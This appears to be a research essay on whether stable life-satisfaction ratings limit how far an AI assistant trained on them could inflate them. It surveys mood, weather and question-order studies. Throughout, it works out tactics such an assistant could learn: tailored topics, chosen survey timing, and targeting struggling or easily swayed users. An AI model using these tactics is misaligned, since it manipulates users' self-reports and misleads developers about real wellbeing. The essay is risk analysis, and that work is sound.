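People's moods are partly stable, as Hudson, Lucas and Donnellan (2017) found in *Day-To-Day Affect is Surprisingly Stable*, which followed a representative sample of Germans for two years. Someone who is usually cheerful will probably be cheerful at most interviews. If that cheerfulness raises the rating each time, it will be part of what stays stable in the ratings. Stability over years therefore can't show by itself that people set their feelings aside when they answer.

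### From day to day and hour to hour

Yearly surveys can't show how much a rating moves in an ordinary week. For that, researchers have to ask the same people every day, or several times a day, and see how far each person's ratings spread around that person's own average. Willroth, John and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Short-Term Variability in Life Satisfaction*, did this with three groups of women, using statements from the Satisfaction With Life Scale:

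- 130 American women, with an average age of 47, answered on eight evenings. All of them had recently been through a stressful event such as a divorce or losing a job. Variation within persons made up 12.5% of the total variance.
- 184 American students answered on fourteen evenings, and the share was 18.4%.
- 222 Canadian students answered five times a day for two weeks, and the share was 34.8%. When the researchers averaged each day's ratings before comparing days, it fell to 24.3%.

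Willroth and colleagues cite two earlier estimates. Heller, Watson and Ilies (2004) found that day-to-day variation accounted for 18% of the variance, and Jayawickreme, Tsukayama and Kashdan (2017) found that week-to-week variation accounted for 9%.

Life satisfaction varied less than mood. On a seven-point scale, the women's life satisfaction ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.72 around each woman's own average, compared with 1.14 for their ratings of positive and negative emotions.

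All these figures for within-person variation include measurement error, so they are upper limits on how much people's views of their lives really changed during those weeks.

Averaging removes most of the fluctuation, whatever its source. The older American women gave ratings on another eight evenings two months later, and their average ratings for the two periods correlated at 0.90. A company could therefore get a dependable measure of its users' life satisfaction by averaging several ratings from each person. But averaging only cancels influences that differ from one evening to the next, so it would do little to correct for an assistant that nudged the ratings upwards every evening.

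Answers vary much more when the question is about the present moment. Anić and Tončić (2024), in *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, asked students in Croatia five times a day for a week how satisfied they were with themselves "at that particular moment". On a scale of 0 to 100, the standard deviation of a student's answers was 16.8 on average, while the standard deviation of the students' averages was 12.8. By those figures, about 63% of the variance was within students rather than between them.

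The students' satisfaction correlated at 0.51 with their positive mood at the same moment, but at only 0.06 with their positive mood at the previous measurement, about three and a half hours earlier. However, the students were judging themselves at that moment, and a judgment of life as a whole may depend less on their current mood.

### Some people's ratings move much more than others'

People differ widely in how stable their ratings are. Of the 536 women in Willroth and colleagues' study, about eight gave the same ratings every time. At the other extreme, one woman's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.84 on the seven-point scale, more than twice the average.

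How much a person's ratings vary is partly a lasting trait. Among the older American women, the variation in each woman's ratings over eight evenings correlated at 0.43 with the variation two months later. Among the students, the correlations between two halves of the same fortnight were 0.63 and 0.74.

The German panel shows a similar range over years. The standard deviation of a member's ratings on the 0–10 scale was below 0.90 for a quarter of members and above 1.59 for another quarter. One member with typical variability gave ratings of 8, 10, 10, 7, 10, 9 and 7 in the first seven years.

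#### Emotion globalizing

Willroth and colleagues think that people differ in how they arrive at their ratings. They describe two women who enjoy an outing with friends equally. One becomes more satisfied with her whole life during the outing and less satisfied when stuck in traffic on the way home. The other rates her life the same both times. The researchers use the term "emotion globalizing" for the tendency to let current emotions affect the judgment of life as a whole.

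The researchers estimated how much each woman's life satisfaction rose when her mood was better than her own average and fell when her mood was worse. This slope is zero for someone whose life satisfaction doesn't change with her mood. Women with steeper slopes had more variable life satisfaction.

Willroth and colleagues also found that emotion globalizing was moderately stable, so a woman who let her mood affect her ratings one week tended to do so the next. This finding comes from only 108 of the Canadian students, the one group with both mood ratings and enough answers per person, and it covers just two weeks.

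The researchers asked these students how far they agreed with "I am satisfied with my life" based on how they had felt during the last 20 minutes, which invites people to answer from their current mood. Students whose positive emotions varied more also tended to vary more in life satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 in the two American groups. The researchers suggest that the more frequent questions, or the fatigue of answering them, could explain the difference, but the wording could too. A student who follows the instruction closely may look like a strong emotion globalizer even if her answers to an ordinary survey don't closely follow her emotions.

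If emotion globalizing does last, an assistant trained on life satisfaction ratings would gain more by cheering up some users than others. It would only have to learn whose ratings rose when it cheered them up, without knowing anything about their personalities. These users might often be already struggling, since women with more variable ratings tended to be more neurotic and have worse psychological health.

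It is unclear whether any of this applies to men. Willroth and colleagues studied women first, then tried to add men but recruited only 71. Among the American students, greater variability went with worse psychological health in women but not in men. The researchers treat that comparison as preliminary because there were so few men.

### Why the estimates differ

The table gives the main estimates as percentages of total variance. The stable share is the variance that persisted throughout the study, so in short studies it includes the slowly changing part. Where the momentary share excludes error, the two shares add up to less than 100%.

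| Interval | Study | Stable share | Momentary share | Does the momentary share include error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Lucas, Freedman and Cornman | 62 | 38 | Yes |
| Five times a day, two weeks | Willroth and colleagues, Canadian students | 65 | 35 | Yes |
| Daily, two weeks | Willroth and colleagues, American students | 82 | 18 | Yes |
| Daily, eight days | Willroth and colleagues, American adults | 87.5 | 12.5 | Yes |
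| Daily | Heller and colleagues | 82 | 18 | Yes |
| Weekly | Jayawickreme and colleagues | 91 | 9 | Yes |
| Four weeks | Eid and Diener | 74 | 16 | No |
| Six weeks and yearly | Schimmack and colleagues | 63 | About 10 | No |
| Yearly, two panels | Lucas and Donnellan, 2007 | About 67, of which 34–38 lasting | About 33 | Yes |
| Yearly, four panels | Lucas and Donnellan, 2012 | About 62 | About 10 | No |
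| Six years | Hinz and colleagues | 66 | Not estimated | |
| Up to sixteen years | Fujita and Diener | 24 at the lowest | Not estimated | |

The largest differences between estimates arise from how researchers treat measurement error. Lucas and Donnellan (2007) had about a third of the variance left over, but that figure includes error. When researchers separate out the error, the occasion accounts for roughly 10–16% of the total variance, or 19% if Ehrhardt and colleagues are right.

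Some of the daily studies found less momentary variation than this leftover, even though they include error too. One reason is that Willroth and colleagues averaged answers to three statements for most of the women, which reduces error. For example, in *Capturing daily well-being* (2026), a diary study of a broader wellbeing questionnaire, differences between people accounted for 43–66% of the variance in single questions but 73% in the total score. Another possible reason is that people who answer every evening remember what they put the night before.

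The results also depend on how often researchers ask. Willroth and colleagues explain the lower shares in the two American groups by suggesting that a woman who rates her life at the end of the day has already mentally averaged over the day's ups and downs. When they averaged the Canadian students' reports over each day, about ten percentage points of the variation disappeared.

The wording has an effect in the same direction. The OECD question asks about "these days", while the American women saw the word "Currently" before each set of statements and some of the Canadian students had to think about the last 20 minutes. The more a question focuses on the present, the more reason people have to consider their mood when they answer. But "Currently" can't have had a very large effect by itself, because the older American women saw it every evening and their ratings still varied less than those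 of either group of students.

Each share also depends on how much the people in the study differ from one another. If two groups fluctuate equally from day to day, the momentary share will be smaller in the group whose members differ more. The older American women ranged widely in age, and their average ratings were more spread out than the students'. This accounts for some of the gap between 12.5% and 18.4%, but the women's ratings also fluctuated less in absolute terms, with a standard deviation of 0.58 points compared with 0.68 for the students.

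## How far do mood and context move a rating when someone changes them on purpose?

Putting people in a good mood can raise their life satisfaction ratings, but probably by only about 0.15 to 0.3 points on a 0–10 scale. The first experiments, in the 1980s, found differences of nearly 2 points, but they had few participants, and much larger studies have not reproduced effects of that size. The biggest effect in a large survey was a drop of roughly 0.6 points when Americans answered questions about politics before rating their lives.

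When a student's mood and life satisfaction rise on the same evening, researchers can't tell from a diary study whether the better mood raised satisfaction or good news raised both. If a researcher instead changes the mood of a random half of the participants, any difference in ratings between the two halves beyond chance must come from what the researcher did.

### Two views of how people answer

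Schwarz and Strack (1988), in *Evaluating one's life*, argue that people form a judgment of their life satisfaction when asked for it. They point out that nobody can answer a question that begins "Taking all things together" by reviewing their whole life, since a survey question usually takes a minute or less. People stop searching their memories once they have enough for a reasonably confident answer, so whatever comes to mind most easily counts most, and that may be something they were just talking about.

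Changing someone's mood is an even quicker way to move their rating. According to Schwarz and Clore's *Mood as Information* (2003), people implicitly ask themselves how they feel about the thing they are judging, and may mistake a mood with some other cause for a feeling about their life. Specific emotions such as anger mislead them less, because people usually know what they are angry about. Schwarz and Strack's chapter *Reports of subjective well-being* suggests that momentary feelings may even override other information about a person's life.

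The opposing view is that people mostly report something they already know. Pavot and Diener (1993) list its assumptions: people have fairly stable levels of wellbeing, remember their usual level, and recall it when asked. Robinson and Klein (2018), in *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, compare this to asking a regular coffee drinker how much they like coffee. A novice might have to think about it, but the regular just answers "a lot".

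In Lucas's summary, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi also argued that reminding people of one part of their life should have little effect on how they rate the whole. Health and close relationships are on people's minds anyway, so a question about them shouldn't change much. People rarely think about local public transport, but few would consider it relevant to their life as a whole even after someone mentioned it.

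Few researchers now hold either view in its pure form. Pavot and Diener thought that the stored-knowledge view ignored potentially powerful influences of mood and context, although Diener had helped create the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Robinson and Klein conclude that some combination of views is probably needed, including a third in which people judge the areas of their life one by one and average the results. A well-timed conversation with an AI assistant could change the part of the answer that people make up on the spot, so it matters how large that part is.

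### The original experiments

The best-known evidence for the judgment model is a 1983 paper by Schwarz and Clore, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, which reports two experiments. In the first, 61 students each sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and wrote a detailed description of a happy or sad event in their life. They then rated their life as a whole. They were told the ratings would help the researchers develop a questionnaire.

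The researchers had told some of the students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. If the students were using their mood as evidence about their lives, those who could blame the room for their sadness should have ignored that sadness when rating their lives. As expected, students who described happy events generally rated their lives higher than those who described sad ones, but a sad mood had no such effect on students who had been told the room was depressing.

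In the second experiment, an interviewer phoned 84 people, either on the first two sunny days of spring after a long grey spell or several days into a new period of rain. She pretended to be calling from out of town. She began some calls by asking, as an aside, how the weather was there, and in others she explained that the study was about weather and mood. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but only if she hadn't mentioned the weather.

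Both experiments had six groups, so an even split would put about 10 people in each group in the first experiment and 14 in the second. Simonsohn (2015) reports in *Rain & Happiness* that the weather effect was 1.7 points on a 1–10 scale, or 1.9 points on a 0–10 scale. For comparison, he puts the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed at about 1.5 points.

In both experiments, pointing out the source of a mood changed ratings only when the mood was bad. Schwarz and Clore had partly expected this because they thought people look for explanations of sadness more than of happiness. A survey could warn users that a recent conversation with an AI assistant may have cheered them up, but if this pattern is real, the warning would be less useful because people seem less inclined to correct for a good mood than a bad one.

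#### Thinking about particular events

Schwarz and Strack also describe a 1985 experiment in which people wrote down three pleasant or three unpleasant events before rating their happiness and satisfaction. Judging by the statistics, each of the four groups had about 13 people. The ratings ran from 1 to 11, so one point is the same size as on a 0–10 scale.

| Events they wrote about | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
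|---|---|---|
| From their present life | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| From several years ago | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Pleasant present events raised ratings by 1.8 points relative to unpleasant ones. For past events, ratings were higher after unpleasant events than after pleasant ones. Schwarz and Strack attribute this to people treating a recent event as part of the life they are judging but using a distant one as a standard of comparison, so that an old misfortune makes the present look better.

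They found the same reversal for future events. Students who described something good they expected in five years' time reported more satisfaction than students who described something bad, unless the researchers had emphasised that they would have left university by then. To try to raise a rating, an assistant could therefore talk about what is going well now or how much worse things used to be, and either conversation would seem natural.

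#### Asking about dating first

In 1988, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked American students how often they went on dates and how happy they were with life in general. About 60 students answered the questions in each order. The two answers correlated at −0.12, which is not reliably different from zero, when the general question came first, and at 0.66 when the dating question came first.

A third group also answered the dating question first, but the researchers introduced the two questions together as covering areas of life that might matter for wellbeing. The correlation was only 0.15. Schwarz and Strack attribute this to a rule of conversation that people avoid repeating what they have just said. For example, someone who has already described their marriage and is then asked "And how is your family?" will talk about the children.

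### Why the early mood effects were probably too large

Lucas reports that Yap and colleagues collected as many studies of mood and life satisfaction as they could find, and that the average study had 11 people per group. With two groups of 11, a difference must reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.15 standard deviations, most studies would find nothing significant, and those that did would overstate the effect about sixfold or more. Because journals preferred significant results, the published effects would have been large whether or not mood mattered much.

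The published effects ranged from about 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, and Lucas has another reason to doubt them. If a sad film lowers a life satisfaction rating by changing mood, it should affect the rating less than the mood, unless mood completely determines the rating. *The Manipulation of Affect*, a meta-analysis of 874 samples with 53,509 participants, reports that such procedures change mood by an average of 1.32 standard deviations. Some of the early studies therefore reported a larger effect on life satisfaction than these procedures usually have on mood.

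Yap and colleagues then ran nine replications, each with 118 to 401 participants. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction, and the significant effects were much smaller than the original ones. Lucas gives the pooled effect size as around 0.15, less than a tenth of the original average, but as about 0.1 in another review. The standard deviation of life satisfaction ratings on a 0–10 scale is usually between 1.5 and 2, so the effect is between 0.15 and 0.3 points.

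The individual replications can't rule out a small effect of mood. Even with 401 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.2 standard deviations to be significant, so a true effect of 0.15 would often go undetected. The more informative pooled estimate, combined with the meta-analysis of mood, suggests that a change of one standard deviation in mood moves the rating by about 0.1 standard deviations. Consistent with this, Eid and Diener's study of repeated ratings found that passing changes in life satisfaction were only weakly related to changes in mood.

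*The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes similar experiments with other kinds of ratings. The researchers induced good and bad moods, but these had little or no effect on how people described their working conditions, health and personality. Job satisfaction, the closest of these ratings to life satisfaction, was one of the few possible exceptions, but the researchers ran so many statistical tests that some differences would have appeared by chance.

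#### How bad a mood can a laboratory produce?

A mood effect of 1.32 standard deviations can still be a small change in mood, because the standard deviation can be quite small. Diener, Cha and Oishi (2023), in *Reinterpreting mood induction experiments*, point out that most experiments change mood only slightly in absolute terms. Even after a procedure meant to make them sad, people often still feel more positive than negative, though less so than before.

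Laboratory experiments therefore mostly compare cheerful people with slightly less cheerful people. They don't measure how much lower someone would rate their life in the middle of a miserable evening, or how much an assistant could raise that rating by cheering them up. They do suggest that an assistant could do little to raise the ratings of users who already feel fine, as most people do most of the time.

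### Weather in large surveys

Researchers can also test the judgment model with large surveys by looking up the weather on the day of each interview. Lucas and Lawless did this for almost a million Americans and found no evidence that weather systematically affected life satisfaction. They also looked for larger effects on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or that differed from the days before, and found none.

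Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, followed the same people in Australia over time and reported robust evidence that day-to-day weather affects their ratings. But Simonsohn looked at their data, with about 90,000 observations, and said that the kind of weather difference studied in 1983 had basically zero effect.

Both statements can be true, because a survey that large can detect tiny effects. If half the interviews took place on sunny days and half on rainy ones, a difference of about 0.02 points would be statistically significant, which is about a hundredth of the difference in the 1983 experiment.

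Simonsohn considers several reasons why the original effect might be real even though the surveys didn't find it. One is that the 1983 interviewer chose days when the weather should have had an unusually strong effect on mood, such as the first sun of spring. But the people she reached on the sunny days were not especially satisfied. The difference came from low ratings on the rainy days, which followed other rainy days and so were more like ordinary weather. Another is that the Australian respondents had already attributed their mood to something else by the time they reached the life satisfaction question, since many other questions came first. Simonsohn replies that the students in 1983 had also spent hours making other judgments before they were interviewed.

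Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about how people interpret their moods, and that the large surveys didn't measure mood. *Evaluating Psychological Research Requires More Than Attention to the N* (2016), his and Clore's reply to Simonsohn, discusses how closely weather and mood are related and how intense the moods were. The objection has some force, because if sunshine hardly changes people's moods, the lack of a sunshine effect doesn't show that mood has no effect on ratings. The laboratory replications are better evidence on whether mood affects ratings, because the researchers tried to change mood directly.

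Weather may also have a larger effect in some groups, even when the average effect is small. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad found a statistically significant effect of weather in two Canadian health surveys, and it was stronger among women and people in poor health (*The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*). In another large study, reported in PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier?*, sunshine on the day of the interview mattered more to the life satisfaction of outdoor workers, younger adults and families with young children.

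### The order of the questions

Schimmack and Oishi did not find such large differences when they tried to repeat the dating result with other groups. In their meta-analysis of the available studies, on average, satisfaction with one area of life correlated with satisfaction with life as a whole at 0.40 when the specific question came first and at 0.32 when it came second.

Small samples alone can't explain why the 1988 study found a much larger effect, because with 60 students in each group, chance would hardly ever produce a gap as wide as the one between −0.12 and 0.66. Dating may have been an unusually effective topic for students, or the study may have been unusual in some other way. Either way, the study is a poor guide to what happens when a survey asks about health or work first.

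A change in correlation also doesn't mean the average rating changed. A question about dating can raise ratings among people with good love lives and lower them among people with bad ones, and the two effects may cancel out.

An assistant could keep these effects from cancelling out by choosing a different topic for each user. Suppose a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.32 means people give the topic 0.08 more weight. Someone whose health is one standard deviation better than average would then rate their life 0.08 standard deviations higher after being asked about it. If the standard deviation of ratings is 2 points, that is a gain of 0.16 points. An assistant that brought up health with healthy users, and work with users who loved their jobs, could raise ratings by about this much for everyone with something to be pleased about.

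### Political questions in the Gallup survey

The economist Angus Deaton found the main exception to this pattern of small effects in Gallup's large daily survey of Americans. Respondents who answered questions about politics just before rating their lives gave ratings roughly 0.6 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, than those who didn't. Deaton later studied the effect further with the psychologist Arthur Stone.

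The sample was far too large for this effect to be a fluke, and Lucas, who doubts most context effects, accepts it as real. The effect doesn't fit Schimmack and Oishi's argument very well. National politics is not an obvious part of most people's personal lives, so by their reasoning it should have made little difference even when Gallup brought it up. Unlike a typical question-order effect, this one also moved the average, presumably because few Americans were pleased with their politicians.

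Deaton also found that the effect disappeared when the interviewer asked a buffer question that turned respondents' attention back to their own lives before they rated them. Nobody has established exactly why the political questions had their effect, but this finding suggests that people were briefly judging politics instead of their lives, or judging their lives in light of politics.

A buffer question would probably be less useful against an AI assistant's influence. It works by getting people to think about their own lives, and a user who has just spent twenty minutes telling an assistant what is going well has already been doing that. The question might even prompt them to repeat the thoughts the assistant encouraged.

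### The size of the effects in points

The table puts the main results on a 0–10 scale.

| What the researchers varied | Difference in rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Sunny or rainy day, 1983 | 1.9 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant present events, 1985 | 1.8 |
| Good or bad mood, nine replications | 0.15 to 0.3 |
| Weather, surveys of the US and Australia | Close to 0 |
| Specific question first, for someone well off in that area | About 0.16 |
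| Political questions first | Roughly −0.6 |

The first two figures are almost certainly too high. The others suggest that a brief, standard change of mood or context can raise a rating by up to about 0.3 points, and that the wrong questions can lower it by twice as much. Even 0.3 may overstate how much an assistant could raise an ordinary user's rating, because mood experiments often compare people in a good mood with people in a bad one. If good and bad moods have equal and opposite effects, cheering up someone in a neutral mood would raise their rating by only half the difference between those groups.

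Schimmack argues more generally on his blog, Replication Index, that the experiments behind the judgment model show what can influence a rating when a researcher sets up the situation to have that effect, not what usually influences one in a real survey. This is a good reason to trust ordinary surveys, but it is less reassuring about an assistant trained on the ratings, because training would favour whatever way of setting up the situation raised them.

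An assistant could also do things that no experimenter in these studies tried, such as talking with the same person for months, remembering what they care about and trying many approaches. Yap and colleagues and their predecessors decided in advance how to influence mood, did the same thing to everyone in a group, and usually did it only once.

Tailoring conversations to each user could matter a great deal if people respond to different things. For example, four kinds of conversation might each raise the ratings of a different quarter of users by 0.6 standard deviations and have no effect on anyone else. A researcher who tested any one of them on a random sample would find an average effect of 0.15, about what the replications found. An assistant that had learned which conversation worked for whom would raise every user's rating by 0.6, or about 1.2 points if the standard deviation is 2.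 These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether people differ this much. But some groups are more sensitive to sunshine, and some women's ratings are more sensitive to their moods, which suggests that people differ somewhat.

Using an assistant for a long time might also make a person's rating harder to move. People could get used to its encouragement, or notice that they feel better about their lives mainly while talking to it. On Schwarz and Clore's theory, people who noticed this would stop treating the feeling as evidence about their lives, at least if they can discount good moods as they apparently can bad ones. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

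## Does high stability limit what an assistant could gain?

High stability doesn't firmly limit how far an assistant could raise life satisfaction ratings. Retest correlations and variance shares describe how ratings vary under ordinary conditions, and an assistant trained on the ratings might create different ones. The gain from a single conversation would probably still be small, around 0.2 points on a 0–10 scale. But training can detect a gain that small if enough people answer, and it can find larger gains among users who are easier to influence.

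### The argument for a limit

Someone who thinks that stability protects the ratings could argue like this:

1. Only about 10–16% of the variance in ratings belongs to the occasion.
2. A conversation can influence only the occasion component, because it leaves people's temperament and circumstances as they were, and measurement error is random.
3. A conversation can't move the occasion component further than ordinary life does.
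4. Gains within that range are too small for training to pick up.

If all of this were true, a company could train an assistant on life satisfaction ratings with little risk of teaching it to inflate them. The 10–16% estimate is reasonably solid, but it leaves room for larger gains than it seems to, and there are good reasons to doubt the rest.

### Turning a share of variance into points

In the invented example, the occasion accounts for a tenth of the variance, or a standard deviation of 0.63 points. Giving every user an occasion one standard deviation better than usual would therefore add 0.63 points. That is almost a third of the total standard deviation, so the share of variance makes the possible gain seem smaller than it is.

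The table repeats the calculation for higher estimates of the occasion share, again assuming that ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Occasion share of variance | Gain if occasions are one standard deviation better | Gain if they are two standard deviations better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.19 | 0.87 | 1.74 |

Even a rise of one standard deviation in the occasion component would be a large effect for a conversation. If occasion effects are normally distributed, only about one in six is naturally that high, and the assistant would have to produce one for every user at every survey. The mood experiments suggest a smaller gain. An effect of d = 0.1 would add 0.2 points, about a third of that standard deviation.

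An assistant that could choose when to ask might raise scores more, without changing anyone's day. If seven days were unrelated to one another, the best of them would be 1.35 standard deviations above average, or 0.85 points in the example. The assistant wouldn't know for certain which day was best, but if its guesses correlated at 0.5 with the truth, it would gain about 0.43 points. That is twice the mood effect. The company could prevent this gain by fixing the survey dates in advance.

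### Influence beyond the occasion

A single chat may affect only the rating given on that occasion, but an assistant that talks with someone for months could affect every rating they give. An effect that recurs in every rating counts as part of the lasting component, so the size of the occasion component is a poor guide to how large that effect could be.

Even some of the measurement error might be open to influence. Suppose Mira is torn between 7 and 8 and picks each half the time, averaging 7.5. If the assistant has made choosing 7 feel ungrateful, she might always pick 8, a gain of half a point. Her answers seemed to vary at random only because nothing was pushing her toward one of them. If the same happened to half of all users, the average would rise by 0.25 points, slightly more than the mood experiments suggest.

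### How an average can rise while the variance stays the same

A variance share also doesn't limit how far the average can rise, since adding a point to everyone's rating changes neither the variance nor the retest correlation. If some users gain more than others, the variance can change, but the change depends on how the gains differ between users, not on their average size. For example, if the original variance is 4 and the gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and are unrelated to people's original ratings, the variance rises to 4.25 whether the average gain is 0.2 points or 2.

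#### The example of height

Inferring a ceiling from variance shares can be misleading, as height shows. Researchers estimate the heritability of height, the share of its variance due to genetic differences between people, by comparing identical and non-identical twins. Jelenkovic, Hur and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and environmental influences on adult human height across birth cohorts*, did this for 143,390 twin pairs born between 1886 and 1994. Heritability ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 in men and from 0.53 to 0.78 in women, with no clear trend across birth cohorts.

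Among European men born from 1886 to 1909, genes accounted for 78% of the variance in height, and each twin's own environment and measurement error accounted for the remaining 22%. The standard deviation of height was 6.27 cm, so the environmental part had a standard deviation of about 2.9 cm. Average height rose from 171.5 cm in that group to 180.7 cm among men born in the 1970s, a gain of more than three of these environmental standard deviations. By the argument for a limit, giving every man an environment one standard deviation better could have added only about 3 cm. Heritability was slightly higher in the later group, at 81%.

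Better food and less childhood disease changed conditions for nearly everyone, whereas the variance in height in 1900 reflected only the differences between childhoods of that time. Average height rose even more in some populations. *A century of trends in adult human height* (Bentham, 2016) estimated that South Korean women born in 1996 were 20.2 cm taller than those born a century earlier.

Height does have a limit. *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?* describes a plateau over about three decades in the tallest populations of Europe and North America. But researchers found the limit by observing that the gains had stopped, and they couldn't have predicted it from twin correlations in 1900.

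#### A wellbeing experiment with twins

There is similar evidence for wellbeing itself. *Stability and Change in Genetic and Environmental Influences on Well-Being* (Haworth, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) analysed data from 750 teenage twins in a ten-week online study. For three weeks the twins did neutral tasks, such as describing a room in their home. For the next three they performed acts of kindness and wrote letters of gratitude. The researchers measured wellbeing by combining happiness and life satisfaction scales.

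Average wellbeing didn't change significantly during the neutral weeks, but it rose once the kindness and gratitude tasks began. Its heritability was 48% at the start, 45% at the end of those tasks and 48% three weeks later, and these differences could be due to chance. The same genetic influences mattered throughout.

The twins knew that the study was meant to improve their wellbeing, and no separate group did only neutral tasks, so some of the rise may have come from their expectations. This hardly matters for the argument about a ceiling, because the average went up while the sources of the differences between the twins stayed much the same, whether they felt better or only gave higher ratings. The gain was small, though, and Haworth and colleagues point out that a larger one might have changed how much each source contributed.

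They sum up the general point as the difference between "what is" and "what could be". Their most extreme example is phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder. It was once entirely heritable, but doctors can now prevent much of the harm with a special diet.

Ordinary life satisfaction data have the same limitation. The occasion component reflects phone calls from friends, tiring commutes and other events before people answered. Almost nobody in the German or British panels had just talked for twenty minutes with a system that had learned what to say from millions of earlier ratings.

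### What would keep the gains small

None of this shows that an assistant could produce large gains. Much of the occasion component comes from events that a conversation can't control, such as an argument at work or a good test result. The study *Swedish Well-Being* describes departures from a person's usual level as driven mostly by the person's situation.

The mood experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the occasion component comes from mood. If a change of one standard deviation in mood changes the rating by 0.1 standard deviations, differences in mood account for about 0.1², or 1%, of the variance in ratings. The occasion accounts for at least 10%, so mood explains at most a tenth of the occasion component. The rest comes from other things, such as news, health or the topics that happened to be on people's minds, and an assistant can change those topics more easily than it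 can change the news.

Events more powerful than a conversation produced most of that variation, so 0.63 points is a poor guide to what a conversation can do. But those events don't cancel a conversation's small effect. If the scale allowed decimals, a user who has had a bad day might answer 6.2 instead of 6, and a user who has had a good day might answer 8.2 instead of 8.

Answers can't go above 10, so a user who already answers 8 can rise by at most 2 points. Suppose the average is 7, 10% of users answer 10 and 14% answer 9. An assistant that pushed answers up by 2 points would add nothing for users at 10, 1 point for those at 9 and 2 points for everyone else, so the average would rise by 1.66 points. If every user answered 10, the average would rise by 3 points, or one and a half standard deviations.

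That is far more than any experiment has achieved, so the top of the scale would matter mainly by changing which users are worth influencing. People who give low ratings have more room to move up, and in the German panel their ratings also varied more from year to year. An assistant trained to raise the average would therefore gain most by focusing on its least satisfied users. That would be welcome if it helped them, but the assistant might instead learn to influence their answers, which would be worrying.

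### What training responds to

Training could pick up a gain of only 0.2 points (d = 0.1) if the gain stands out from chance variation in the reward. Psychologists would call an effect of this size very small, but they are usually asking whether it matters in someone's life.

Suppose a company randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant and collects 10,000 ratings for each. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the average for each version has a standard error of 2 / √10,000 = 0.02 points, which is how far it would typically be off by chance. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028 points. A gain of 0.2 points is about seven standard errors, so chance would almost never produce it.

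Ten thousand ratings are not many for a large company. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If one in ten thousand of them rated their life one week, that would make 80,000 ratings, enough for four comparisons of this size.

#### How stability makes inflation easier to learn

Most of the variation in those 10,000 ratings has nothing to do with the assistant. Some users are lastingly more satisfied than others, and these differences are noise for training. A developer can remove much of the noise by comparing each rating with a baseline for that user, such as the average of their earlier ratings.

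Suppose Ana, who usually answers 5, gives a 6 after a conversation, and Ela, who usually answers 9, gives an 8. Ana's conversation looks like a failure and Ela's like a success when compared with an overall average of 7, but comparing each answer with that person's own baseline reverses both judgments.

In the example, a good enough baseline would remove the lasting and slowly changing parts, which make up 70% of the variance. That would leave a variance of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. The table shows gains in standard errors, with 10,000 ratings per policy.

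| Average gain, in points | Using raw ratings | Using each user's own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Comparing 3,000 ratings with users' baselines is as informative as using 10,000 raw ratings. The more stable people's ratings are, the more noise a baseline removes. High stability therefore gives training a clearer signal of any small inflation, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument for a limit requires.

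Developers already use versions of this method. In group relative policy optimization, a common way of training language models, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each counts as good or bad depending on whether its reward beats the group's average. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a paper from Apple, changed the comparison. They divided users into groups with similar preferences and compared each reward with the past average for that group:

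adjusted reward = (reward − group's past average) / group's past standard deviation

Their models learned faster and reached higher rewards than with the standard method. One model correctly predicted which of four films a user would watch next 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% with the standard method. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) analyses the same problem mathematically and finds that sharing a single baseline causes errors because users differ in both the average and the spread of their rewards. The same arithmetic applies to life satisfaction ratings from single users, although neither paper used such ratings and Wang and colleagues worked with groups.

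#### From detecting a gain to learning one

Comparing two finished policies is easier than training a better one. During training, the model tries many different replies, and a rating given weeks later doesn't show which of them helped. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and argue that as the delay grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training shifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Han and colleagues also caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from a model's responses than hearts are.

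Their own results show that training can produce even a very small effect when the feedback is immediate. Hearts were so rare that the 28% increase meant only about three more per 10,000 messages. That is an effect of less than 0.01 standard deviations, under a tenth of the mood effect on life satisfaction. The model that Meta trained to predict hearts could still guide training to it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions had correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts.

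A life satisfaction reward would fall between these cases. If the survey came right after a conversation, a company could train a model to predict ratings from what the assistant had just said, and a 0.2-point difference would be a comparatively strong signal. If the survey came a month later, the company might still keep whichever policy scored higher, without knowing why it did. Choosing between policies is slower than training on individual replies, but it can still favour policies that inflate ratings.

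### When some users are easier to move

A tactic can be worth using on some people even if it has no effect on average. Suppose an assistant learns to tell users how much worse off others are. This raises the ratings of 20% of users by one point, because they feel lucky, and lowers everyone else's by 0.25 points, because they find it tactless. The average effect is zero, but an assistant that used the tactic only on the 20% would raise the overall average by 0.2 points.

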